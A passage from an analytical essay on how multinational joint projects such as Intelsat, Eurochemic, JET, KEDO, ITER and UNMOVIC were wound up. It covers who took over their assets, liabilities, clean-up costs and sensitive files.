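The signatories did not have to agree on what the fleet was worth or find the cash to buy anyone out. A signatory that was pessimistic about the company could try to sell its shares, while a more optimistic one could keep them. Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda could not easily have done the same with their railway and harbours in 1977, because each wanted to control the parts on its own territory, whereas Intelsat's satellites were not on any member's territory.

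But shares were of limited use to members that depended on the satellites and had invested little. When the company was sold in 2005, its shares fetched about $3 billion, so a 0.05% stake was worth about $1.5 million. That would not have made up for losing a country's telephone links with the rest of the world.

The members therefore kept the original organization and gave it a new role. It became the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (ITSO), which is based in Washington and now has 149 member states. Schmalenbach calls the change a special case of succession because the functions went to a private corporation. Since the member states never dissolved the organization, they still had a legal person that could make a contract with the company and try to enforce it.

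### The company's promises

In return for the satellites and the use of the orbital positions, the company signed a public services agreement with ITSO. ITSO's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) sets out the agreement's three "Core Principles": the company must maintain worldwide coverage and connections, serve its "lifeline" customers, and give everyone access to its system without discrimination. Lifeline customers were mainly in countries that were poor or had few connections, and that relied on Intelsat for basic links. Special contracts guaranteed them capacity and protected them against price increases.

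The members gave up the orbital positions on different terms from the satellites. ITSO calls the positions and their frequencies the "Common Heritage" of its member states, which had let Intelsat's system take priority over their own national and regional ones. The United States and the United Kingdom hold the registrations and license the company to use them. The treaty requires both governments to report to ITSO every year and consult it on what the company needs to do to keep its promises.

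ITSO has few means of enforcement. It can demand information from the company, take the company to arbitration under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce, and make its case to the two licensing governments, which have much more power over a satellite operator than ITSO does. The agreement has no fines for poor performance, and neither side can amend it without the other's consent. ITSO's *Contribution from the Director General on ToRs 1, 3 and 5* (2025) lists weak enforcement among the organization's main problems and suggests adding financial penalties.

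The company also pays for ITSO to supervise it. At the conversion, the members set up an annuity to fund ITSO for twelve years. After that, the company's chief executive and ITSO's director general were to negotiate the sum "in good faith", based on what ITSO had spent in the first twelve years. A separate $500,000 fund was to cover the cost of any arbitration.

The contracts that protected lifeline customers had ended by about 2022, although the company's general duty to serve them continues. ITSO's *DG Contribution on WG Recommendations* (2026) calls for new measures to ensure the company meets that duty. Without the contracts, it is harder to say what a lifeline customer can demand, or at what price.

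### From telephone companies to private equity

For the first few years, the company belonged mostly to its former signatories, which were also its customers. Many of them wanted the network to reach everywhere for their own reasons. The ORBIT Act required a public sale of shares, but Congress postponed the deadline several times and then allowed an alternative.

In January 2005 four private-equity firms, Apax, Apollo, Madison Dearborn and Permira, bought the company for about $3 billion and took on some $2 billion of its debt. The signatories received cash, and the largest payment went to Lockheed Martin, which had bought COMSAT. The sale completed the conversion for the signatories as investors, and most of the company's customers no longer had a vote in how it was run.

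The new owners borrowed heavily. In 2006 the company bought PanAmSat, one of the competitors that had campaigned against Intelsat's privileges. That July ITSO (2006) petitioned the FCC to change the company's licences, arguing that the risk of insolvency after the merger was "real and not 'speculative'". In 2008 the FCC added conditions to some of the licences, including a requirement that Intelsat remain a party to the public services agreement. These conditions protected the promises better than arbitration could, because a satellite operator can't do business without its licences. But the FCC decides whether to enforce the conditions, and it answers to the United States rather than to ITSO's 149 members.

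The member states also amended their treaty in case Intelsat went bankrupt. Since January 2017, if the company goes bankrupt, gives up a frequency or misuses it, the United States and the United Kingdom may license that frequency only to operators that have signed a public services agreement, according to ITSO's website. The change allows another operator to replace Intelsat and take over its public duties.

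An operator that replaced Intelsat would probably promise less. ITSO's draft agreement for other operators allows for one that takes over a single satellite. Such an operator could not cover the whole world, so it would promise only to contribute to worldwide coverage. If several operators divided the orbital positions among themselves, parts of the world could lose service even if every operator kept its promise.

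### The arbitration and the bankruptcy

ITSO's funding rose from $1.3 million in 2001 to about $1.8 million by 2019. Intelsat cut it sharply in July 2019, according to ITSO's *Informe de la Directora General sobre el Convenio de Financiamiento* (2026). Late that year, ITSO started arbitration over the funding and over Intelsat's failure to provide information about its network.

Intelsat filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in the United States in May 2020, with debts of about $15 billion. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while it renegotiates its debts, and Intelsat's satellites stayed in service. The filing suspended ITSO's arbitration. ITSO maintains that the bankruptcy kept it from a final ruling in its favour, but no arbitrator decided the case. Intelsat's position on the money was at least arguable, since the agreement obliged it to negotiate but set no minimum sum.

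By then ITSO had spent all of its arbitration fund. It covered 2021 and 2022 with short-term settlements from Intelsat and about $111,000 in voluntary contributions from member states, which have not been repaid. These contributions helped keep ITSO open as a supervisor, although its members had set it up so that they would not have to run or finance a satellite system.

The 2017 treaty amendment did not help much. It restricted use of the frequencies to operators that had signed a public services agreement, but Intelsat had signed one in 2001, so Intelsat could apparently keep using them while it was bankrupt and in dispute with ITSO over that agreement.

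The bankruptcy also raised the possibility that Intelsat could drop the agreement. American law lets a bankrupt company reject an "executory" contract, roughly one under which both sides still have important duties to perform. The other side then has only a claim for damages, which may be worth little. ITSO's *AP-42 Tentative Agenda* (2025), for the Assembly of member states in autumn 2026, lists a legal opinion on why the agreement is not executory and cannot be rejected.

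ITSO could argue that Intelsat could not reject the agreement in bankruptcy, because ITSO did its part in 2001 by handing over the assets and only the company still had obligations. The company could reply that the agreement also gave ITSO continuing tasks, such as deciding who qualified for a lifeline contract. Even if ITSO won on this point, a bankruptcy court could treat the company's unperformed promise as an ordinary debt, and reduce it along with the others, if money would be an adequate substitute. ITSO would do better to argue that no payment could replace a country's connection to the outside world. Intelsat did not reject the agreement, so no court had to decide.

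Intelsat came out of bankruptcy in February 2022 with less than half its earlier debt, and its creditors became its owners. ITSO's position improved little. On 3 July 2025, two weeks before the next change of owner, Intelsat agreed to pay ITSO $999,000 for the year, less than the $1.355 million that the member states had approved. ITSO describes the offer as "take it or leave it". According to ITSO's *AP 41 WG Meeting 5 Final Report* (2026), the company also insisted on monthly instalments and missed the first, and ITSO had to postpone paying its staff.

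### SES and the question of who must keep the promises

SES, a satellite operator based in Luxembourg, completed its purchase of Intelsat on 17 July 2025 for $3.1 billion. SES had bought New Skies in 2006, so the two companies that the members created from Intelsat's fleet now have the same owner.

ITSO had told the FCC that the purchase would fundamentally change its relationship with Intelsat, because responsibility for the Core Principles would pass to SES. It also thought a financially stronger operator might be better able to honour them. SES and Intelsat told the FCC they intended to remain parties to the public services agreement. The FCC approved the purchase on 11 July, finding that it changed neither Intelsat's duties nor its licence conditions, according to ITSO's *Informe de la Directora General sobre la adquisición de Intelsat por SES* (2026).

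ITSO and the companies therefore agree that the duties survived the sale, but it is less clear which company has them. ITSO's *Informe de la Directora General sobre las posibles revisiones* (2026) argues that the agreement passed automatically to SES, because it binds the parties' "successors". But Télé Satellite et Numérique's *ITSO : la France défend la couverture satellitaire de l'outre-mer*, a trade-press report on the Assembly of autumn 2026, says that under American law only the Intelsat subsidiary now has the duties.

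The second reading fits ordinary company law better, because a buyer of a company's shares does not normally become a party to the company's contracts. The Tin Council's members did not have to pay its brokers for much the same reason. The FCC's finding does not settle the matter in ITSO's favour, since it concerned Intelsat's duties. ITSO's best evidence is probably what SES has done since, including its promise to remain a party and its agreement to pay ITSO directly.

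The difference could become important as SES combines the two fleets. SES could put new satellites and customers in other parts of the group and let the old Intelsat satellites retire. The subsidiary would still have to serve the whole world, but with fewer and fewer satellites and customers. There is no sign that SES plans this. Still, the member states looked closely at Intelsat's statements of intent at the Assembly. Even France, a rich member with its own space industry, was worried about keeping the frequencies and about Intelsat 18, a satellite that matters to its overseas territories.

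SES has so far treated ITSO better than Intelsat did. In December 2025, SES agreed to pay ITSO $1.2 million a year through fiscal year 2028. This is less than the $1.3 million ITSO received in 2001, and worth only about half as much after inflation. It is also less than 0.05% of the revenue SES expected for 2025. SES did not agree to refill the arbitration fund, so ITSO would have to find money elsewhere to take a dispute with SES to arbitration.

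### Whether the public duties held

The duties have formally remained in force through every change of owner since 2001 and through a bankruptcy. The FCC has confirmed them, and neither Intelsat nor SES has publicly claimed to be free of them.

It is much harder to tell whether the company has met these obligations. Intelsat agreed in 2006 on what its reports should cover, but later stopped reporting in full. In its report for 2025, ITSO says it had too little information to assess whether Intelsat had fully met its obligations. This doesn't show that the company broke them, but ITSO isn't giving lifeline customers much protection when it cannot tell after 24 years whether the company is doing what it promised.

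Other operators now also offer worldwide coverage, so many countries that depended on Intelsat in 2001 have more choice. Competition, rather than the agreement, may therefore provide some of the service that the members wanted to protect. ITSO replies that none of the other operators has promised to keep capacity available for lifeline users. The lack of such a promise matters most where a commercial operator might leave.

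ITSO may not judge the company impartially, because the company pays its budget. In May 2025, while ITSO was in dispute with Intelsat, its director general suggested penalties. By February 2026, ITSO had a new director general and a three-year funding deal, and it preferred to let the relationship with SES develop before proposing any amendment. Waiting has good practical reasons, since SES would have to agree to an amendment and has little reason to. But ITSO would also risk its next funding deal by pressing too hard.

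When Inmarsat, a satellite organization for shipping, became a company in 1999, a similar supervisor remained, the International Mobile Satellite Organization (IMSO). According to ITSO, IMSO has a more cooperative relationship with its company and receives its whole budget at the start of each year. IMSO's *Public Service Agreement with Inmarsat* (2026) shows that IMSO has a narrower job, which is to check distress and safety communications against international maritime rules. IMSO now also supervises two other satellite systems, so it no longer depends on a single operator.

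The members could have made ITSO stronger in 2001, when they still owned the assets and could set conditions on the transfer. They could have given it a permanent endowment instead of a twelve-year annuity, set the penalties in advance, and required any later buyer to sign the agreement. They could also have kept a special share with a veto over changes to the public duties, as some governments did when they privatized national companies. These terms would have lowered the value of the signatories' shares, and many signatories were telephone companies that stood to gain from a high price. ITSO now has to ask SES for improvements of this kind.

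## Nuclear projects and equipment that cannot be moved

Intelsat's satellites were in orbit, outside any member's territory, and investors were willing to buy them. A nuclear plant, by contrast, stays in the country where its owners built it, and cleaning it up after it shuts may cost far more than the site is worth. The members of a joint nuclear project therefore have to agree on who will pay for the clean-up as well as who gets the plant.

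### Belgium takes over Eurochemic

A reprocessing plant chemically extracts the usable uranium and plutonium left in spent nuclear reactor fuel. Thirteen European countries built one together near Mol in Belgium. They owned it through Eurochemic, a joint-stock company founded in December 1957, in which governments, public bodies and private firms could hold shares.

The construction budget rose from $21.4 million to $35.75 million. Belgium paid 14.3% of it, and Belgium, France and West Germany together held more than half the shares, according to *Eurochemic*, a brochure from Belgoprocess, the Belgian company that now runs the site.

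The plant opened in 1966 and reprocessed about 220 tons of fuel from the members' reactors. It could handle only 60 tonnes of uranium a year, too little to compete with the large national plants that France and Germany wanted. Belgoprocess says the two countries quit the partnership soon after the opening, but Eurochemic's *Activity Report 1981* (1982) still lists both as shareholders. They probably lost interest in the plant but kept their shares. By then, only the Netherlands (in 1975) and Turkey (in 1980) had formally withdrawn.

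Eurochemic stopped reprocessing at the end of 1974, which left it with a contaminated plant and a large amount of radioactive waste. Belgium was interested in the plant because it might want to reprocess its own fuel there. In a convention with the Belgian government that came into force on 30 October 1978, Eurochemic agreed to transfer the site to a Belgian company or public body. The two sides also fixed what Eurochemic still owed Belgium.

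Eurochemic stayed on to treat the waste. By the end of 1981 it had mixed 1,414 cubic metres of medium-level waste into bitumen and stored the mixture in 7,908 drums. The contents of four drums caught fire that December, with limited consequences. Meanwhile, more than 190 employees maintained the installations in case Belgium decided to restart them.

Belgium set up Belgoprocess in 1984 for a possible restart of the reprocessing plant, and the company took over the staff in 1985. The government then abandoned reprocessing, and in 1986 it told NIRAS, its radioactive-waste agency, to acquire all of Belgoprocess's shares (Belgoprocess, 2008). Belgium had agreed to take the plant partly for its industrial value, but eight years later only the clean-up remained.

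### The clean-up bill

The other members continued to manage the waste jointly for about ten years while Belgium took over the installations in stages, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *History of the Eurochemic Company, 1956-1990* (1996). Belgoprocess adds that the thirteen countries put together a budget to help the Belgian government pay for decommissioning, which means dismantling the plant and removing its radioactive material.

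But Belgium took on the open-ended part, undertaking to cover every clean-up obligation on the site that dates from before 1989. The latest estimates are in *Spending review*, a study led by Belgium's federal budget ministry, SPF BOSA. By the end of 2021, Belgium had spent €1,483 million on the Eurochemic site and a nearby site that had belonged to its own nuclear research centre, and it expected to spend another €5,211 million.

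Because the study combines the two sites, some of this money is unrelated to Eurochemic, but the figures still show how unreliable such estimates are. The previous estimate put the future cost at €2,443 million in 2015 prices. Inflation accounts for only 11% of the increase since then, and new projects for 30%. More than half comes from higher waste fees, waste that NIRAS has yet to accept, and studies of how to dispose of it.

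Dismantling the main reprocessing building was a fairly small part of the job. In 2008 Belgoprocess put the cost at €175 million and said the figure had barely changed over the years. The work needed about 600 person-years instead of the 403 first planned, but more thorough cleaning left less radioactive waste to store, and the savings roughly offset the cost of the extra labour. Belgoprocess expected to finish the demolition in 2012.

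Several other buildings on the site were still highly contaminated when the budget ministry's team reviewed them. In 2005 the Belgian state and NIRAS had given themselves five years to agree on the site's final condition, but SPF BOSA's *Spending review* notes that they had still not explicitly defined it. It is hard to know what a clean-up will cost until that condition is decided.

Electricity users have paid much of the money. Kristof Calvo, a Belgian member of parliament, calculated that they paid €550 million through their bills between 2003 and 2013 towards cleaning up old nuclear sites, according to The Brussels Times' *Belgian nuclear waste sites will cost at least € 3 billion*. The government raised the funding for the two sites to €114 million for 2023 (Belgian Council of Ministers' *Financement des passifs nucléaires*).

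If the members had split the whole cost in the same proportions as the construction budget, Belgium would have paid about a seventh of it. The other members had a fair argument against this, since Belgium had wanted the plant for its own purposes and decides how thoroughly and how quickly to clean the site. Belgium also uses the site to treat and store radioactive waste from the rest of the country. But the plant's own waste came from reprocessing fuel for all the members, and most of them no longer have to pay for it.

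### Who kept Eurochemic's knowledge

The members had never planned to keep the technical knowledge in one place. They sent staff to Mol for training, and firms from the participating countries built different parts of the plant. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *EUROCHEMIC 1956-90* (2019) describes the training of specialists as one of the company's main achievements, and Belgoprocess reports that early employees later held key posts at other nuclear organizations and companies.

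When Belgium took over the plant, the other members kept the knowledge they had gained there. France and Germany could use it in the national projects that made Eurochemic uncompetitive. A joint project can easily help create its own competitors by training its members' engineers.

Belgium did gain expertise in decommissioning. Eurochemic was the first civil reprocessing plant to be decommissioned, and Belgoprocess had to develop its own methods for removing radioactive material from metal and concrete. It began with a pilot project on two small storage buildings, where its staff learned how to do the work and got a better idea of the cost.

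### The Joint European Torus

The Joint European Torus (JET) was a ring-shaped machine at Culham in Oxfordshire for research on nuclear fusion, which releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. It belonged to a Joint Undertaking, a legal body that the European Community set up under its atomic energy treaty. The Council of the European Communities' *Decision 1978/471* (1978) gave the Undertaking a term of twelve years from 1 June 1978, which was later extended to 31 December 1999.

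The machine was still useful at that point, and European scientists wanted to keep working with it, so ownership was separated from research. The United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA), which ran the Culham site, became the owner and operator, while a European team under Jérôme Pamela kept charge of the scientific programme. Farrar reported in *Times Higher Education* that EU governments and the European Commission had signed an agreement on further funding.

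He put the funding at £1 billion over three years, which looks too high for JET alone. Almost two decades later, the EU was paying about £60 million a year, or 88% of JET's running costs, according to the UK Government. That implies a total of about £68 million a year, or roughly £205 million over three years. The £1 billion may have covered European fusion research more widely.

The British authority started in a much better position than Belgium had with Eurochemic, because it received a working machine and a customer that paid for most of its operation. The other countries kept access to the experiments without owning a radioactive machine. Britain also had an incentive to continue the arrangement, which postponed the cost of dismantling JET and supported jobs at Culham, in Oxfordshire.

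JET stopped its fusion experiments in December 2023, 24 years after the handover. UKAEA's *Decommissioning* describes the remaining work as "the UK's liability", and the British government is funding it. UKAEA expects to finish in about 2040, according to its *JET’s repurposing and decommissioning programme*. The owner was left with the machine, although the users had paid most of the running costs. Some of the machine's radioactivity came from experiments after 1999 that were part of the European programme.

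UKAEA wants to reuse some of JET's facilities, free up land for a cluster of fusion businesses, and develop dismantling methods that it can sell abroad. It also wants to recover as much as possible of the tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that JET used as fuel. A new four-year phase of the work began in April 2026 (UKAEA).

These benefits depend on continued funding. Nuclear Engineering International reports that budget limits have already forced the programme to cut its research, and that UKAEA had to work hard to keep experienced staff after the experiments ended. This problem is common with old scientific machines, because the people who know where everything is may retire or move to newer projects before dismantling begins.

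### The unfinished reactors in North Korea

Belgium and Britain were members of the projects they hosted, but North Korea, the host of the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) project, was the organization's customer and, for much of the time, its adversary.

Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea froze the reactors that could supply it with plutonium for weapons, in exchange for a promise of two modern power reactors. The United States, South Korea and Japan founded KEDO in 1995 to build them at Kumho, on North Korea's east coast, and the European Atomic Energy Community joined in 1997. The main contractor was KEPCO, South Korea's state-controlled electricity company.

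South Korea was to pay 70% of the $4.6 billion budget, and Japan about $1 billion. North Korea promised to repay the cost without interest over twenty years, starting after it had the reactors.

KEDO suspended construction in December 2003, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. The last workers left in January 2006 and the board ended the project on 31 May, with about a third of the work complete. South Korea had spent about $1,137 million on the reactors, Japan $407 million and the European members $18 million, for a total of $1,562 million. The United States had separately spent about $400 million, mostly on heavy fuel oil for North Korea.

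Ending the project created new costs. KEPCO had ordered reactor parts from many suppliers, which now held half-finished equipment and had claims for cancelled work. KEDO had no income of its own, and its members did not want to contribute more money.

In December 2006 KEDO agreed to give KEPCO its rights to all the reactor equipment outside North Korea. In return, KEPCO took responsibility for the costs and claims that arose from closing the project. South Korean officials estimated the costs and claims at $150–200 million and the spending on the equipment at about $830 million.

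The equipment was probably worth much less than it had cost, so this was probably less generous to KEPCO than it looks. Many of the parts were unfinished, and they fitted a type of reactor that South Korea was about to replace with a larger one. KEPCO was the obvious buyer because it operated reactors of the same type and already had contracts with the suppliers. An outside buyer would have had to value hundreds of incomplete components and find a use for them.

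The exchange also saved KEDO from the Tin Council's problem of many creditors competing for a few assets, because one company took the assets and dealt with the claims. It helped that the South Korean government controlled that company and had been by far the largest funder of the reactors, so South Korea would bear most of any loss and receive most of any gain. The members had provided most of their money for the reactors as loans, which KEDO had no means of repaying.

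North Korea refused to let the departing workers remove their machinery from Kumho, including 93 pieces of heavy equipment and 190 other vehicles. South Korean officials valued the vehicles, equipment and building materials left behind at about 45.5 billion won, then roughly $45 million. South Korean newspapers later reported that North Korea had removed some of the machines and vehicles for its own use.

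KEDO demanded compensation from North Korea for its losses, and North Korea demanded compensation for the electricity it never received, but neither paid. Kenya eventually compensated Uganda for the East African assets it had kept, because it needed a settlement, but KEDO had no comparable leverage over North Korea once construction stopped.

The losses at Kumho could have been much larger. Under the 1994 agreement, North Korea had to satisfy international nuclear inspectors before KEDO delivered the key nuclear components. It had not done so when the project collapsed, so the most valuable equipment was still in factories abroad. The buildings and foundations were a loss in any case because they could not be moved.

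### ITER plans for its own end

ITER is a much larger fusion machine that seven members are building at Saint-Paul-lès-Durance in southern France. The members are the European Atomic Energy Community, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. They agreed in 2006 on how to close it, long before it could become radioactive.

The agreement divides the work into two stages, deactivation and decommissioning. The Council of the European Union (2007) describes the ITER Organization, the international body that runs the project, as fully responsible for building, operating and deactivating the machine. During deactivation, which should take no more than five years, the organization must bring the facilities to a condition agreed with France. France then takes over the site and carries out the decommissioning.

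While ITER operates, the organization must build up a decommissioning fund from the members' contributions, which it then hands to France together with the facilities. The European members are to provide 34% of the fund, Japan and the United States 13% each, and the other four members 10% each. The planners estimated that decommissioning would cost €530 million in 2001 prices, so a member with a 10% share would pay €53 million.

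A member that withdraws while the machine is operating still has to pay its share of the decommissioning cost. Without this rule, a member could use the machine for fifteen years and leave just before decommissioning to avoid the expense. CERN, by contrast, would divide a deficit only among the states that were still members when it closed.

Once France accepts the fund and the facilities, the ITER Organization has no further liability for them unless the two have agreed otherwise. France must report regularly on the progress of the dismantling and the techniques it uses to the members that paid into the fund, so they can learn from the work even though they no longer own the machine. France also remains bound by the agreement's rules on peaceful use.

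The members also keep the intellectual property. Each has a free and irrevocable licence to use the others' inventions from the project in publicly funded fusion research. For commercial fusion, members must license their inventions to one another on terms at least as good as those they offer outsiders. These licences continue after the agreement ends or a member leaves, so the members do not need to divide the inventions. Trade secrets that a company brought into the project have stronger protection.

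The ITER agreement's weak point is its timetable. The agreement came into force in October 2007 for 35 years, with the last five set aside for deactivation, so operation would have to stop in 2037. Under the schedule that ITER's managers proposed in 2024, research would begin only in 2034, leaving about three years for it. The members can extend the agreement by up to ten years, which would allow operation until 2047.

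This matters because the organization builds up the fund only during operation. If $K$ is the decommissioning cost and $n$ the number of years of operation, then without interest the members need to set aside

$$f = \frac{K}{n}$$

each year. At €530 million, twenty years of operation would require €26.5 million a year. Thirteen years, from 2034 to 2047, would require about €41 million, and three years would require €177 million. If the members cancelled ITER before it operated, there would be no fund at all, although the machine would also be much less radioactive. The agreement partly covers this case by requiring them to provide for decommissioning if they end it early by common consent.

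### What the host should receive

The contribution rule treats a site as an asset that the members can sell. With a contaminated site, the host may need payment for taking it. Suppose a laboratory's land and buildings are worth $L$ to the host and cost $K$ to clean up. If the host's agreed share of the net cost is $p_h$, the other members should pay it

$$F = (1 - p_h)(K - L).$$

If the site is worth $50 million and the clean-up costs $200 million, the net cost is $150 million. A host with a 20% share bears $30 million of that, and the other members pay the remaining $120 million.

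The host and the other members have opposite reasons to misjudge the value of the site and the cost of cleaning it up. The other members want a high value and a low clean-up estimate. A host that hopes to reuse the plant may agree with them, as Belgium probably did in 1978, and later find that it has no use for the plant.

A single payment also puts all the risk of higher costs on the host. If the clean-up in the example turned out to cost $400 million, the host would bear $230 million, whereas 20% of the new net cost would be $70 million. ITER's fund has the same weakness. France gets a fund based on an estimate, and if the estimate is too low, France normally cannot ask India or Japan for more.

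Sharing the actual costs would be fairer to the host, but the other members would have to keep paying for decades for work they do not control. The host would also have less reason to economize, since the other members would pay most of any extra cost. As a compromise, the host could cover small overruns, and all the members could share any cost above a set limit. An independent body would then have to check the host's spending, and the members would have to stay in touch long after the project had ended.

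None of this helps much if the host is hostile. Even with a precise formula for compensation, its former partners need a way to make it pay. They are better protected if they keep the most valuable parts abroad until the host has met its obligations, as KEDO did. For a data centre, those parts would be the chips, since it is of little use without them. This works only until the project is finished. After that, the other members need something else that the host wants, such as spare parts, fuel or further payments.

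## Dangerous knowledge and material left by joint programmes

When the North Korean reactor project collapsed, its most sensitive parts were still in factories abroad, so nobody had to worry about what North Korea might do with them. Other joint programmes have ended with something dangerous already in their members' hands. The wartime atomic partnership left bomb designs and uranium, the UN inspectors in Iraq left files on weapons programmes, and the campaign against smallpox left samples of the virus. The contribution rule is little use in these cases because it works by selling the assets, which would be dangerous with something like smallpox.

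### The Quebec Agreement

Britain was ahead in atomic research in 1941. That July, a British committee concluded that a bomb was feasible, perhaps within two years, but might be too expensive for Britain alone. In October President Roosevelt proposed that the two countries coordinate their work or even run it jointly. Churchill did not reply until December, and the projects stayed separate. By 1943 the Americans had overtaken the British and could largely set the terms of cooperation.

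On 19 August 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill signed the secret Quebec Agreement. Their countries agreed to pool their resources for building nuclear weapons and never to use them against each other. Each country also needed the other's consent to use the weapons against anyone else or to pass information to other countries. The US president would decide what commercial benefit Britain could draw from atomic energy after the war. A Combined Policy Committee supervised the joint work, and Canada had a seat on it although it had not signed the agreement.

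The agreement did not cover how the partnership would end. In September 1944, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in a short note to continue full collaboration after Japan's defeat until both decided to stop. Roosevelt died the following April, and American officials could not find their copy of the note. The Senate had approved neither the agreement nor the note, and few members of Congress knew about them.

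### Shut out by one member's law

In the summer of 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, or McMahon Act. It created a legal category, "restricted data", that covered the design of atomic weapons and the production of their explosive material, and it made no exception for wartime partners. Technical co-operation with Britain and Canada largely stopped. The British could complain that the United States had broken its word, but an agreement between two leaders did not override an American statute. Congress later put similar pressure on Intelsat's other members, although they received shares.

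Britain still had the knowledge its scientists had gained from doing important work in the American project. They came home knowing a good deal about bomb design but much less about the large reactors that made plutonium, which the Americans had mostly kept closed to them. Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one off Western Australia on 3 October 1952.

So the act delayed Britain's bomb and made it more expensive, but didn't stop Britain from becoming a nuclear power. It did even less to hold back the Soviet Union, which tested a bomb in August 1949. John Cairncross, a British official, had given Moscow the 1941 committee's report, and Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had passed on details of the bomb itself. The Americans had some reason to worry about leaks from their partner, but most of the damaging leaks had already happened by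 1946.

The United States fully reopened the exchange only when Britain needed it less. Britain successfully tested a hydrogen bomb design in November 1957, and the two governments signed a new agreement on nuclear weapons co-operation the following July.

### Dividing the uranium

Unlike knowledge of how a bomb worked, a given tonne of uranium could be used by only one country. In 1944 the United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust to buy uranium and thorium, mainly from the Belgian Congo, and split the cost equally. According to the Nuclear Museum, Leslie Groves, the American general in charge of the Manhattan Project, wanted to supply his own plants and keep ore from other countries, especially the Soviet Union. His staff searched tens of thousands of documents to locate the world's uranium. In minutes published by the US State Department, Groves told the Combined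 Policy Committee that the Trust sought exclusive control of all deposits and supplies, wherever they were.

During the war the ore went to the United States, which had the only plants that could use it. Early in 1946 the British asked for a share. In a memorandum published by the US State Department, they proposed that the committee allocate the ore after hearing from each government. Each would pay for what it received, and the Trust would hold any ore left over. This method suits a commodity because the governments don't have to agree on permanent percentages.

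The Americans and the British were arguing about supply more than price. The Americans needed ore for their weapons plants, and the British wanted to be sure of having some when their own plants were ready. The US State Department's *Foreign policy aspects of United States development of atomic energy* lists a memorandum from the American members, a committee meeting on 15 April, and a message from the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, that reached President Truman the next day. The governments eventually agreed to split new Congolese ore equally for the rest of 1946, which matched what each was paying.

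Britain had ore it could not yet use, since its first large plutonium reactor did not start until 1950, while the Americans worried about running short. By 1947 the US State Department hoped to end most of the wartime agreements, move most of the British stockpile to the United States and Canada, and limit future British supplies to what Britain consumed. It opposed making uranium a condition of American aid to Europe and agreed that the United States should not offer technical information in exchange for ore.

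The settlement of 7 January 1948 nevertheless dealt with both material and knowledge. The United States received all the Congolese ore for 1948 and 1949. It could also draw on the stock in Britain if its own reserve fell below a year's minimum requirement, as later committee minutes from the US State Department show. Britain and Canada received limited technical information. The settlement ended the Quebec Agreement, including Britain's veto over the use of the bomb and the US president's say over British commercial projects.

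The uranium therefore went to the country that could use it soonest, even though Britain had paid half the cost. Britain gained more from having the ore in England than from its written rights, because the Americans had to ask for the ore. Britain had nothing similar to withhold in the argument over bomb designs.

The deal was temporary. In June 1950 the US Atomic Energy Commission was pressing for a longer-term allocation, and Britain was asking for 505 tons of uranium oxide for that year, according to an American document published by ICAAD, a human-rights organization.

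### The inspectors' files on Iraq

The Security Council created the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) in December 1999 to take over the search for Iraq's banned weapons. UNMOVIC had no member states of its own, so the Council could close it by a vote. Its inspectors left Iraq just before the American-led invasion of March 2003, but the Council took more than four years after that to agree to close it.

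*Update Report No. 10*, by Security Council Report, an independent group that follows the Council, gives several causes of the delay. Some members wanted outside oversight of Iraq's military sites until the country had a legitimate government. The United States and Britain wanted the closing resolution to mention the Duelfer report, which presented the findings of a separate weapons search after the invasion. Russia doubted that report because UNMOVIC had not seen the material behind it, and wanted UNMOVIC to write its own final report. Members also disagreed about whether to keep a list of experienced inspectors.

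On 29 June 2007, the UN Security Council ended the mandate of UNMOVIC, its weapons inspectors in Iraq. It adopted resolution 1762 by fourteen votes to none, with Russia abstaining (United Nations, *Security Council Terminates Weapons Inspectors' Mandate in Iraq by Vote of 14-0-1*, 2007). The Council told the Secretary-General to keep weapons information under strict control and send the spare money to the Development Fund for Iraq.

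Money was the easiest part of UNMOVIC's closure, because the commission had run on a share of Iraq's oil revenue and there were no members' contributions to return. By November 2007 the UN had transferred $25.1 million to Iraq and kept $12 million for unpaid bills, archiving and disposal, with anything left over to follow. Iraq received the surplus as the only contributor, even though it had paid because of sanctions rather than by choice.

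The Council recommended giving Iraq all equipment that was neither useful for weapons nor subject to export controls. UN officials had to consult whoever had sold or donated the rest, so a government that had lent a sensitive instrument to international inspectors did not have to let it pass to Iraq.

Some of UNMOVIC's files could have helped someone build a weapon, including Iraq's declarations about its programmes, its purchasing records and the inspection reports. Governments had supplied other material in confidence, including intelligence and overhead images. The files also named people, companies and countries that had sold Iraq what it needed. Destroying all this would have been the surest way to prevent a leak, but later inspectors might have wanted the evidence.

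The Security Council's members chose to seal UNMOVIC's files. Under the Council's *Letter dated 21 November 2007 from the President of the Security Council* (2007), "confidential" information stays closed for 30 years and "strictly confidential" information for 60. If the periods run from UNMOVIC's closure, they end in about 2038 and 2068. The files do not open automatically when these periods end. The Secretary-General reviews them every five years, consults any government that provided information in confidence, and may recommend declassification, which goes ahead unless a Council member objects.

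A government, or an organization such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, can ask for earlier access to a file. The Council wanted a committee of three to consider each request, and the Secretary-General staffed it with senior officials from the UN's disarmament, legal and political departments. Any one of the Council's fifteen members can still object and keep the file closed. This veto protects governments that shared intelligence, but a member could also use it to hide what its own companies had sold to Iraq.

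UNMOVIC closed on 29 February 2008, and three support staff stayed for another three months. In June the Secretary-General reported that the archiving was complete, although the UN was still building the secure storage area. He had not sent the monthly updates that the Council had requested.

Sealing the archive protected only the UN's copies. Governments that had supplied intelligence presumably kept their own, and Iraqi scientists still had their expertise. According to the Arms Control Association, Demetrius Perricos, UNMOVIC's last head, warned that people with that expertise might still be in Iraq, along with more than 7,900 items with both civilian and weapons uses.

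### Two stocks of smallpox virus

Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century before the World Health Organization (WHO) declared it eradicated in 1980. Laboratories still had the virus, but the number holding it fell from 75 in 1975 to two by 1984, one in Moscow and one at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta, according to Shchelkunova and Shchelkunov (2022), in *Smallpox, Monkeypox and Other Human Orthopoxvirus Infections*.

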